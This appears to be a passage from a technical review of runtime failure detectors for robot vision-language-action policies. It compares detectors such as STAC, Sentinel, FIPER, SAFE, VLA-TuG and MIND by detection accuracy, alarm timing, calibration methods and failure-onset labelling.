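If most of the delay comes from waiting for the policy, an obvious remedy is to call it more often. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed how soon a policy can respond to a sudden event. They distinguish robots that pause after each chunk until the next is ready from robots that keep moving while the network computes. Pausing lengthens the time between images because the real world, unlike a simulation, cannot be stopped during a call.

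The table applies their formulas to figures from Podolinsky and colleagues' benchmark, a 54 ms call and 20 actions a second, again assuming that one observation is enough.

| How the robot runs | Time between images | Delay | Average | Alarms within 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses during the call, 8 actions | 454 ms | 54–508 ms | 281 ms | 21% |
| Moves during the call, 8 actions | 400 ms | 54–454 ms | 254 ms | 24% |
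| Moves during the call, 2 actions | 100 ms | 54–154 ms | 104 ms | 96% |

Removing the pause makes the motion smoother but saves only 27 ms on average, half the duration of a call. Executing fewer actions before the next call saves much more, but the new chunk has to arrive before the robot has used up the old one. At 50 ms per action, a 54 ms call requires at least two actions.

Faster calls would also shorten the evidence time. The CUSUM example takes 7.3 s at 2.5 observations a second and 2.1 s at 10. The real gain would probably be smaller, because images taken 100 ms apart resemble each other more than images 400 ms apart.

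Lu and colleagues also shorten the call. Policies of this kind typically refine a whole chunk of actions in about ten rounds before the robot can execute any of it. In their method, the first action is ready after one round, and the network refines the later ones while the robot is already moving. The policy responds sooner, but a monitor benefits only if it had to wait for those rounds. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe and Seligmann and colleagues' feature score don't benefit, because the probe reads an earlier part of the network and the score needs only one round.

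Another approach, used in *Acting While Understanding*, is to split the policy in two. A fast part plans new actions at every control step, using the latest finished interpretation of the scene from a slower part that runs in the background. A monitor that reads the fast part could get new data at every control step, but one that reads the slow part would have to wait for the next interpretation. Before splitting a policy, an engineer would need to check which part shows the failure.

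Such a split can also make the policy itself worse. In the simulations of *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, running the two parts separately without retraining slightly lowered the success rate compared with running them together. Training the fast part on outdated interpretations, like those it would receive on the robot, raised the split version's success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

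## Recorded runs: how early in an episode detectors raise an alarm

The delay formulas assume that the monitor's score rises when a run goes wrong. Researchers usually check this on recordings. They let a policy attempt a task many times, label each run as a success or a failure, and then play the recorded images and actions through the detector as if they were arriving live. This lets them compare several detectors on the same runs, including ones too slow for a real robot. But nothing reacts to the alarms, so a recorded run continues to its end whether or not a stop would have helped.

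### How a recorded test scores a detector

The label applies to the whole run, so an alarm at any point counts as a correct detection if the run failed and as a false alarm if it succeeded. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. A detector that raises an alarm in every run scores 50 percent, as does one that never raises an alarm.

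These figures depend on the threshold. To evaluate the score without choosing a threshold, researchers often use ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly.

Papers usually measure alarm time from the start of the episode, in seconds or as a share of the time limit. An alarm at 5 s in an episode with a 20 s limit has a relative alarm time of 0.25. Papers treat missed failures differently, which can change the average a lot. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) averages only over the failures that the detector caught. *SAFE: Multitask Failure Detection for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) counts each missed failure as 1. A detector that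 caught half of all failures at 0.2 and missed the rest would average 0.2 by the first method and 0.6 by the second.

Run length can also reveal whether a run failed. Gu and colleagues ran some of their tests in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds. Failed runs therefore last until the time limit, and a detector that only measured elapsed time would appear perfect. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one. Seligmann and colleagues instead let every run continue to the time limit, even after the robot had finished the task.

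Römer and colleagues found the same problem in STAC, whose total grows with every policy call. Adding up scores over the whole run worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted longer than successful ones. They conclude that such totals detect failures mainly by the length of the run, and their own detector adds up only the most recent scores.

### What the detectors measure

STAC compares overlapping plans, so it catches a policy that wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but not one that steadily carries an object to the wrong place. Agia and colleagues' Sentinel system uses a vision-language model to catch these steady failures, and the model needs the video of the run so far. When GPT-4o was given only a single image in a simulated box-closing task, it classed every run as a failure, including the successful ones.

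SAFE, which is unrelated to the gripper system of the same name described earlier, uses a small network with one or two layers to turn features from the policy's last layer into a failure score. One version adds up its outputs over the run, while another carries a memory from step to step and gives a new score each time. Gu and colleagues train the network on both successful and failed runs. They label every moment of a failed run as a failure, which saves them the considerable work of marking when the trouble began but also trains the network to give high scores before anything has gone wrong. An early alarm from a detector trained this way may mean only that the task looks difficult.

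FIPER, a detector by Römer and colleagues, needs no data from failed runs and checks for two signs of failure at once. The first is unfamiliar observations, which it detects with two networks that take the policy's encoding of the camera images as input. One network has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. The score is the difference between their outputs, which is small in familiar scenes and larger in unfamiliar ones.

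FIPER's other sign is uncertainty about what to do. The program samples a batch of action chunks, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and counts how many of the sampled positions fall into each cell. For each future moment it computes the entropy

E = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of samples in a cell, and it adds up the results over the chunk. If half of the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, in two tight groups, E is 1 bit. If eight samples land in eight different cells, E is 3 bits. The two groups may lie further apart than the eight scattered samples, so a measure of spread such as the variance could wrongly rate the clear choice as more uncertain.

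In VLA-FAIL, either of the two scores can trigger the alarm. The feature score is a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary. The program computes it for each action in the chunk and uses the largest value. The consistency score divides the mismatch between overlapping plans by how far the robot plans to move, so a one-centimetre mismatch counts for more during slow, precise work than during a wide swing.

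### Setting a threshold from successful runs

All of these detectors need a threshold, and failed runs are often too dangerous or expensive to collect for setting one. Conformal calibration uses successful runs alone. Suppose a laboratory has recorded M of them and accepts a false-alarm rate of δ. It takes the highest score in each run, sorts these values from low to high, and uses the value in position

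k = (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. With 50 runs and a δ of 5 percent, k is 49. The new run triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the top two of 51 places, which has a probability of about 4 percent.

With only 20 runs, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest score among them, and one odd run can push it far too high. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated on 20 runs and give this as one reason some detectors missed so many failures. In their block-stacking task with π0.5, the feature score alone caught only 3 percent of failures. With fewer than 19 runs, this method cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Agia and colleagues had ten runs for their real robot. Even with the threshold at the highest of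 ten scores, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

Many scores start low and rise during a run, so a constant threshold may be too high at the beginning. A conformal band instead changes over time to follow the score's usual course. Some of the successful runs are used to calculate the average score at each moment, and the others to measure how far a normal run strays from it.

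The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones. Gu and colleagues calibrated on known tasks and tested on new ones, and their false-alarm rate exceeded the target in three of five sets of tests. The false-alarm rate also depends on how a detector combines its scores. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so its false-alarm rate cannot exceed that of either score alone. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, so two thresholds that each allow 5 percent false alarms could together produce up to 10 percent.

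Römer and colleagues measured how these choices affect the alarm time. The table gives averages over five tasks and over thresholds set to target false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 percent.

| Alarm requires | Type of threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Relative alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Both signs | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
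| Both signs | Set separately for each moment | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

Even the strictest version exceeded its target, presumably because the tests included unfamiliar conditions. The version with separate thresholds gave the best balance by the team's own measure, and FIPER's headline results use it. It has no guarantee for the run as a whole, because a score with a small chance of crossing its threshold at each moment has many chances to cross during a run. It raises alarms much earlier than the band does, but it also interrupts more than twice as many successful runs.

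### Accuracy and alarm times

Agia and colleagues report alarm times in seconds, so their results are easier to relate to a stopping time. In the simulated task, two mobile robots closed a box together. The policy succeeded in only 41 percent of runs when the boxes had unfamiliar sizes. The last row covers ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair.

| Detector | Task | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Average alarm time |
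|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to familiar images | Box | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| STAC | Box | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Vision-language model | Box | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel (both) | Box | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Sentinel (both) | Chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The image comparison raised the earliest alarms, but they are useless here because it flagged every unfamiliar box, including those the robots closed without trouble. STAC did far better, but its alarm time is hard to interpret. Its alarms came after 7.2 s on average with familiar boxes and took twice as long with unfamiliar ones. The detector may have been slower with the unfamiliar boxes, or the failures may have begun later.

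STAC's accuracy also depended on the kind of failure. STAC caught only 44 percent of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way. Sentinel caught 93 percent, but its false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. On the chair task, each group had only ten runs, so one run changes the result by 10 percentage points.

FIPER's tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and the same chair task. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78 percent, compared with 68 percent for STAC, and its relative alarm time was 0.30, compared with 0.42. Its accuracy varied widely by task, reaching 96 percent on the chair task but only 66 percent on sorting blocks.

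Gu and colleagues gave SAFE a harder test because they wanted one detector that works on tasks it was not trained on. In simulation they used three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. On new tasks, the better version of SAFE reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.78, and the best of the simpler methods reached 0.74. They also recorded 780 runs on a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and held back three tasks at a time for testing. No detector exceeded 0.64 on the held-back tasks, which means that even the best one scored the failed run lower in more than a third of pairs of one failed and one successful run.

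In one of the real failures that Gu and colleagues illustrate, the alarm came after the policy had frozen, and in another it came after the object had slipped out of the gripper. They present both as signs that the detector's alarms match human judgement, and both alarms did correctly identify a task failure. But if the object had been a glass, the second alarm would have come too late to save it. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

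### One measure for precision, recall and alarm time

A detector that raises earlier alarms is hard to compare with one that raises fewer false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues propose a single measure that covers both, the area under the penalised detection time curve (AUCPDT). For a given threshold, they record the relative time of the first alarm in each failed run, or 1 if there is no alarm. The average of these values is the penalised detection time (PDT). Because missed failures count as 1, PDT also reflects recall, the share of failures that the detector catches. They then compute the precision P, which is the number of failed runs with an alarm divided by the number of all runs with an alarm.

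They repeat this for every possible threshold and discard those that are no better than another in either precision or PDT. With the remaining thresholds sorted by precision, the measure is

AUCPDT = Σ (P_k − P_{k−1}) × PDT_k

The sum starts at the task's failure rate, because a detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run has that precision. A lower AUCPDT is better. Suppose half of all runs fail, and a detector reaches a precision of 0.8 with a PDT of 0.3 and a precision of 1 with a PDT of 0.6. Its AUCPDT is (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.3 + (1 − 0.8) × 0.6 = 0.21.

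A detector with no useful signal has a PDT of 1 throughout, so its AUCPDT equals 1 minus the failure rate, which is the success rate. STAC scored exactly this value with X-VLA on five of the six real-robot tasks. Because this baseline depends on the success rate, raw AUCPDT values are not comparable across tasks. Dividing by the success rate corrects for this and gives the average PDT over the range of precision. The table gives the corrected values for VLA-FAIL, which Seligmann and colleagues tested on 62 to 235 runs per task and policy.

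| Task | X-VLA: success rate | AUCPDT | Average PDT | π0.5: success rate | AUCPDT | Average PDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Filling a drawer | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Stacking cups | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Toy kitchen | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Stacking T-shapes | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
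| Toy mixer | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

By AUCPDT alone, X-VLA's failures with the T-shapes look by far the easiest to detect early, in large part because the low success rate limits how bad the score can be. After the correction, VLA-FAIL does slightly better on the drawer and the mixer. For π0.5 in the kitchen, the AUCPDT could plausibly be anywhere between 0.16 and 0.39.

VLA-FAIL was among the three best detectors on nearly all tasks. Its feature score tended to raise alarms earlier, while its consistency score was more accurate, particularly when the robot began to jerk. Neither score helps much when a policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the features and plans then look normal.

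AUCPDT covers all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. With thresholds set from 20 successful runs, VLA-FAIL caught 33 to 100 percent of failures across the tasks other than cup stacking. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 33 percent.

### Accuracy rises as a run goes on

A detector that waits longer has more data from the run to use. To measure how much the extra data helps, *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) recorded 1,400 simulated runs of OpenVLA on ten tasks. Each run included one of seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera, different lighting or an altered instruction. The robot succeeded in 751 runs and failed in 649. Each run ended when the robot succeeded or after 220 actions.

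Their predictor estimates the probability of failure from the kind of change, simple statistics of the robot's movements so far, and a running average of the policy's internal features. They tested it on each of ten tasks after training it on the other nine.

| Actions executed | ROC-AUC | Successful runs still going | Failed runs still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 751 | 649 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 751 | 649 |
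| 60 | 0.85 | 751 | 649 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 598 | 649 |
| 120 | 0.92 | 226 | 649 |
| 160 | 0.84 | 25 | 649 |

All the runs are still going up to action 60, so the rise from 0.69 to 0.85 comes from longer observation. After that, successful runs start to finish and drop out of the comparison. By action 120, 70 percent of them have finished, and the predictor has to distinguish failures from unusually slow successes. That may be easier or harder than the original problem, so the 0.92 is not directly comparable with the 0.85.

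By then, elapsed time alone also predicts failure well. Of all the runs, 46 percent fail. Among those still going after 120 actions, 74 percent fail, and among those still going after 160, 96 percent fail.

Zhu and colleagues also compared runs at the same fraction of their final length, which keeps all 1,400 runs in the comparison. ROC-AUC was 0.83 a quarter of the way through, 0.92 halfway and 0.97 at three quarters. But during live monitoring, a run's final length is unknown. The halfway point is action 110 in a failed run and action 50 in a success that takes 100 actions, so the predictor has data from more than twice as many actions in the failed run.

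A detector's accuracy at a checkpoint also differs from its accuracy when it is used to stop the robot. At action 60, the estimated probability of failure was at least 50 percent in 71 percent of the failed runs and 13 percent of the successful ones. A monitor that stopped the robot the first time the estimate reached 50 percent would have stopped 84 percent of the failed runs and 51 percent of the successful ones by that point, because many successful runs had crossed the threshold earlier and dropped back.

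The same number of actions can take different amounts of time. At 20 actions a second, 60 actions take 3 s. But OpenVLA outputs one action per call, and a call took 179 ms on Zhu and colleagues' computer. A real robot that waited for every call would need almost 11 s for the same 60 actions.

### Early in the episode, but early enough?

Suppose a run may last up to 20 s, the alarm comes after 10 s, and the robot needs 0.5 s to respond. The relative alarm time is 10/20 = 0.5, whatever happens in the run.

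| What happens | Time of harm | Lead time | Can the alarm prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glass slips at 6 s and falls 1 m | 6.45 s | −3.55 s | No, the glass is already broken |
| The arm hits a shelf | 10.3 s | 0.3 s | No, the arm is still moving |
| The robot pours water beside a cup | 14 s | 4 s | Yes |

The relative time also depends on the time limit that the researchers choose. If they let failed runs continue for 40 s instead of 20 s, the relative time of an alarm at 10 s falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although the glass breaks at the same moment. Detectors tested on long tasks with long time limits can therefore appear faster than those tested on short tasks.

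Relative times are also coarse. Papers usually give them to two decimal places, and in a 20 s run a difference of 0.01 is 200 ms, which is longer than the 150 ms available for the alarm in the first section's example. A detector could improve enough to prevent that collision without a change in its published score.

These measures are reasonable for failures in which the robot merely gets stuck. Without an alarm, someone would notice the failure when the time runs out, so an alarm at 0.3 saves 70 percent of the wait. Seligmann and colleagues define PDT with this comparison in mind. They also have good reason not to measure from the failure onset, since marking it takes a lot of work and is arbitrary when a policy may drop a block, pick it up again and still succeed.

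The moment of damage is often much easier to identify than the start of the failure. A force sensor can record when a grip exceeds a safe limit, and a video shows when a glass hits the floor. Researchers could measure the lead time from the alarm to that moment without deciding when the run began to fail. For objects that slide off a tray, Shangguan and colleagues also found the last moment at which an alarm would still have helped, by replaying runs with an emergency stop.

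## Recorded runs: whether the alarm comes before the failure

An alarm five seconds into a run may come before the robot's first mistake or long after it. Several research groups have therefore marked the failure onset in each recorded run and checked whether the alarm came before or after it. The result depends on both the detector and how the researchers chose the onset time.

### Marking the moment of failure

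Suppose a gripper grasps a cup too close to the rim at 3 s, the cup slips out at 5 s, and the robot keeps moving its empty gripper until time runs out at 20 s. The failure could reasonably be said to start at 3 s or at 5 s.

*FailPatch* (2026) asks a vision-language model for the earliest visible mistake or wrong commitment, before the run becomes irreversible, which would be the poor grasp. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), Park, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for the first irreversible mistake, or the point where the robot is clearly beyond recovery, which is more likely the slip. For the LIBERO-Recover recordings, Liu and colleagues asked for the first observable failed grasp or placement, or the first movement of an object that spoils the current plan.

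In simulation, a program can label the time of failure without anyone watching a video, because the simulator tracks the position of every object. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) used the first moment when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped the right one or made almost no progress towards its target over 25 steps. If none of these happened, they used the end of the run. The progress rule can only mark a stall 25 steps after it began, and nobody has checked these labels by hand.

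In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) label each failure at the earlier of two moments: the last time the robot drops the object, or the step by which 90 percent of successful runs had reached the stage that the failed run never reaches. If a robot misses its grasp at 3 s and 90 percent of successful runs have grasped the object by 6 s, the label is 6 s.

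Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *ProTracer*, measured by how much language models miss the annotated onset. Their short test runs averaged 12 s and their long ones 54 s.

| Method | Short runs: average error | Within 0.5 s | Long runs: average error | Within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video only | 1.32 s | 28% | 10.22 s | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video and raw robot readings | 0.90 s | 48% | 10.11 s | 25% |
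| ProTracer | 0.59 s | 71% | 4.06 s | 40% |

ProTracer uses the gripper and arm readings to find the moments when the robot changes what it is doing, then gives a language model images from those moments and a written description of the motion. The readings help because a camera may not show a failure immediately. In one run, the gripper opened too soon at 13.7 s, but the spill wasn't visible until 16.4 s. If the failure were labeled at the spill, an alarm at 15 s would count as early, even though it came 1.3 s after the gripper opened.

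Some failure-time labels look more precise than they are. *WorldGuide* (2026) has a model give the failure time to a tenth of a second and tells it to answer even if the moment is mildly ambiguous. Park and colleagues checked their labels with four machine-learning researchers, who agreed with GPT-5.2 in 90.7 percent of 304 ratings of 76 failed runs. The raters saw the model's answer first and could accept small differences, so their agreement shows that the labels are plausible, but not that four people working separately would have picked the same half-second.

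The labels also depend on how the run ended. Dong and colleagues mark an onset only in runs that end in failure, so a missed grasp followed by a successful retry doesn't count. Mahato and Ren likewise delete any recorded mistake if the run later succeeds. If a robot drops a plastic cup, picks it up and finishes the task, an alarm at the drop counts as false, although the same alarm would have been correct if the cup had been glass and broke.

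### Scoring alarms against the onset

Podolinsky and colleagues use the onset of failure to train and score their probe, VLA-TuG. To label it, they had Gemini 3.5 Flash estimate the failure time from video of each failed run, then choose a single frame from a slowed clip around that time. If the robot made no clear mistake but was too slow, the label is the end of the run. Labelling cost about one cent per failed run. The collection has 3,180 simulated runs, of which 1,537 failed. Another 399 runs, 254 of them failures, come from a real Kinova arm.

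A failure counts as detected early if the first alarm comes at or before its onset. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures early but also interrupts more successful runs, so the score covers a range of thresholds. It is the area under the curve of the percentage of failures detected early against the false-alarm rate, up to a rate of 40 percent, divided by the width of that range. The score runs from 0 to 100.

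A score of 100 means the monitor catches every failure in advance without false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of randomly chosen runs would score 20, because it would stop the same share of failed and successful runs.

The table compares VLA-TuG with two versions of SAFE. During training, SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure. "Seen" means new runs of tasks from the training data. The first two simulated tests use LIBERO tasks in which an object sometimes blocks the camera's view. The other three use LIBERO-X, a larger benchmark. GR00T is a VLA from Nvidia.

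| Test | VLA-TuG: seen | SAFE with memory: seen | SAFE with running sum: seen | VLA-TuG: unseen | SAFE with memory: unseen | SAFE with running sum: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO, GR00T | 70.5 | 74.1 | 62.9 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 64.6 | 59.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 | 64.7 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
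| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 62.5 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 44.5 | 40.1 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

VLA-TuG's clearest lead is on new skills, where it scores 30 percent higher than the better SAFE version. On new combinations of familiar skills and objects, it leads by less than one point. On seen tasks the two methods are often close, and a simple distance measure sometimes beats both. That measure scored 71.2 on the seen tasks of the new-skill test but only 15.9 on the unseen ones.

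The real-robot result on unseen tasks is weak. Both VLA-TuG and the better SAFE version score only about five points above random alarms, and their scores have standard deviations of 12 and 19 points across data splits.

VLA-TuG's lead on the real robot also depends on the labeled failure times. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure time one second later, SAFE overtook VLA-TuG, 26.8 to 26.3. On LIBERO-X, the order of the methods stayed the same even with a two-second shift. They did not move the labels earlier, which would show how many alarms came only just before the onset of failure.

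### Training only on the time before the failure

Once a cup has fallen, the images show an empty gripper. A probe trained on such images may learn to recognise a failure that has already happened. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore label every step of a failed run up to the onset of the failure as a failure, and leave out the steps after it. They compared this with three other ways of labelling the same runs. The scores below are for unseen LIBERO-X tasks.

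| Steps labelled as failure | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the onset | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Only the last 2.4 s before the onset | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| The whole run | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 s before the onset and everything after | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

Labelling the time after the failure as well clearly hurt performance, as expected. Labelling only the last 2.4 s before the onset worked worse than labelling the whole period before it, which is more surprising. If the probe mainly recognised the beginnings of a mistake, those last seconds should contain most of the useful signs. The probe may partly be recognising situations in which the policy tends to fail, long before anything goes wrong. On the smaller LIBERO tests, the choice of labels mattered less, and with π0.5 on unseen tasks, labelling the whole run scored slightly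 higher.

The early-detection score counts an alarm ten seconds before the onset the same as one a tenth of a second before it. Both can be useful, but they call for different responses. If the probe predicts at the start that the policy will probably fail, the operator can choose not to run the task. An alarm just before a collision requires a fast stop.

A detector's score also depends on the mix of failures in the test. In LIBERO-X, 37 percent of failures involved acting on the wrong object, while only 11 percent involved knocking over, pushing away or dropping something. The network's activity can reveal a wrong choice of object early, but not a sudden slip, so a high score on LIBERO-X is weak evidence that a detector can warn of drops.

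### When calibration gives no guarantee

The conformal thresholds in the previous section limit false alarms but not missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues limit both. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to detect by the onset. Learn-then-Test, a statistical method, tries many thresholds on labelled calibration runs and accepts only those for which the data give strong evidence that both limits hold. With at least 90 percent probability, every accepted threshold meets both limits on new runs from the same conditions. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

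The test used 14 splits of the LIBERO-X data. The last two columns show how often the limits also held on unseen tasks, where the guarantee does not formally apply.

| False-alarm limit | Minimum detected early | Splits without a guarantee | False-alarm limit held | Early-detection minimum held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 14 of 14 | — | — |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
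| 25% | 35% | 6 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 4 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On seen tasks, both limits held in every split that received a guarantee. But the guarantees are weak by the standards of machine safety. With a false-alarm limit of 20 percent, the guarantee still allows up to 65 percent of failures to begin without an alarm. The actual results on seen tasks were better, with 58 percent of failures detected early and 10 percent false alarms.

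The number of refusals depends partly on how Podolinsky and colleagues chose the early-detection minimums. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest minimum that at least half of the splits could support. A higher minimum would have led to more refusals.

The method also needs many calibration runs. It accepts a threshold only if a monitor whose true false-alarm rate exceeded the limit would have at most a 0.25 percent chance of producing so few false alarms in calibration. For a 20 percent limit, this takes at least 27 successful runs, even if none triggers a false alarm, because 0.8²⁷ is about 0.0024. The real-robot tests had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs, so Podolinsky and colleagues did not attempt a guarantee there. The simulated splits had 66 to 90, which allows at most one false alarm for a 10 percent limit.

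A refusal to return a threshold is useful because it shows before deployment that there is too little evidence to support one. The simpler conformal method always returned a threshold at these limits, but its false-alarm rate exceeded the limit in 29 to 43 percent of splits, even on seen tasks. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, which covers only the average over possible calibration sets, so the rate can be higher for an individual set.

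From the two limits one can also calculate the minimum share of alarms that are real. If a share π of all runs fail, the false-alarm limit is α and the early-detection minimum is β, that share is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With the 20 and 35 percent limits and the high failure rate in LIBERO-X, at least 71 percent of alarms are real. For a policy that fails in only 5 percent of runs, the same limits guarantee only that at least 8 percent are real. If the monitor's error rates stay the same, an alarm is less likely to be real when the policy fails less often.

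### Alarms shortly after the onset

Ahmed and colleagues train their monitor, MIND, on successful runs and on the part of each failed run after the onset. They leave out the earlier part because the policy may still be behaving normally then.

MIND breaks the policy's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. It keeps those that reliably coincide with a fact or decision that can be named, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". The failure score depends on which of these are active, how long they have been active and how often they switch on and off. MIND raises an alarm after three consecutive scores above the threshold. If the policy decides to close the gripper while the feature for being near the bowl is still inactive, MIND can report that the gripper closed too early.

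In simulated tests with π0.5, MIND caught 99 percent of 77 failures and raised false alarms in 3 percent of 88 successful runs. The alarms came a median of 10 steps after the onset. A monitor that used the full internal activity instead of the named features took 25 steps. With OpenVLA, MIND's median delay was 17 to 28 steps, depending on the tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues' simulations run at 20 steps a second, so a 10-step delay lasts half a second. A glass dropped from one metre would hit the floor in less time than that. Waiting for three high scores accounts for two of the ten steps. The delay from the actual mistake may be longer, since the onset label can be a deadline that passes some time after the mistake.

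In one version of MIND for OpenVLA, only 7 to 21 percent of alarms came before the onset of failure. Ahmed and colleagues regard this as a strength because it suggests that the monitor responds to the failure itself rather than to incidental differences between runs. Such a monitor is useful for explaining failures, but its late alarms limit how many fast failures it could prevent.

In another test of MIND, a real robot had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. The robot failed in 11 of 19 attempts, always at the lid step. MIND caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successful attempts. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot.

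The operator typically stepped in about two seconds after things went wrong, so a typical alarm probably came close to the onset. A two-second lead over a person watching the robot is useful, and it is longer than any of the Franka stopping times given earlier. But this lead is measured to the operator's stop, not to the moment of harm. If the lid could have broken something one second after the onset, the operator would have been too late, but an alarm two seconds before the operator acted would have left about a second to stop the robot.

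With so few attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 94 percent. The result also comes from the best of several monitors Ahmed and colleagues defined in advance, which probably makes it somewhat optimistic. Their main version did not clearly beat chance on this task. In a cup-stacking task, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first, where the attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

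Park and colleagues trained a detector without onset labels. It learns to give each failed run at least one score above the highest score of a successful run, and to keep its scores higher after the sharpest rise than before it. On unseen tasks, its alarms came before the labelled onset by an average of 1.9 percent of the run's length with OpenVLA and 5.2 percent with π0. In a 25 s run, these leads would be about 0.5 s and 1.3 s. Some alarms may still have come after the onset, and the averages leave out missed failures.

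### An accurate score with frequent false warnings

Mahato and Ren tested whether OpenVLA's internal activity changes shortly before a failure. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the policy's success rate from 57 to 17 percent. They then trained a simple probe to recognise the last steps before each failure.

In the failed runs, the probe distinguished steps at most 15 before the failure from all other steps with a ROC-AUC of 0.972. But on runs with a clear image, it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run.

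The ROC-AUC compares steps within failed runs, so it doesn't show how the probe scores a run with a clear image. Unlike the ROC-AUC, the warnings depend on a threshold, which Mahato and Ren set so that 5 percent of all steps in the clear-image runs scored above it. Each warning required two consecutive scores above the threshold, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause.

Warnings were active during 2.63 percent of the steps. An average run had 3.32 warnings of three steps each, or about 10 steps in total, so it must have lasted about 380 steps. At 20 steps a second, that is 19 s, with a warning roughly every 6 s. A threshold that is acceptable for a single step can therefore be far too low for a run of hundreds of steps.

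Even in failed runs, most steps are not close to the failure. Suppose a run has 500 steps, 16 of them within the window, and a threshold flags 90 percent of those 16 and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 14 steps correctly and 24 wrongly. ROC-AUC can still be high because it depends on the share of each group that is flagged, and here one group is about 30 times as large as the other.

The ROC-AUC of 0.972 is also probably too optimistic for new situations. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and they present the result as a pattern found in hindsight. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.689 when the camera image shifted instead of being partly covered.

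They also report that warnings in the covered-image runs came an average of 182 steps, or about 9 s, before the failure. This is weak evidence of early warning, because these runs averaged 10 warnings each, and a monitor that warns so frequently will often warn long before a failure by chance. The probe had also learned to recognise only about the last second before a failure. The robot stood still during each warning, which changed the course of the run.

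### A measure based on lead time

An alarm does not have to come before the onset to prevent harm. By the inequality in the first section, it is early enough if

detection delay ≤ time to harm − response time

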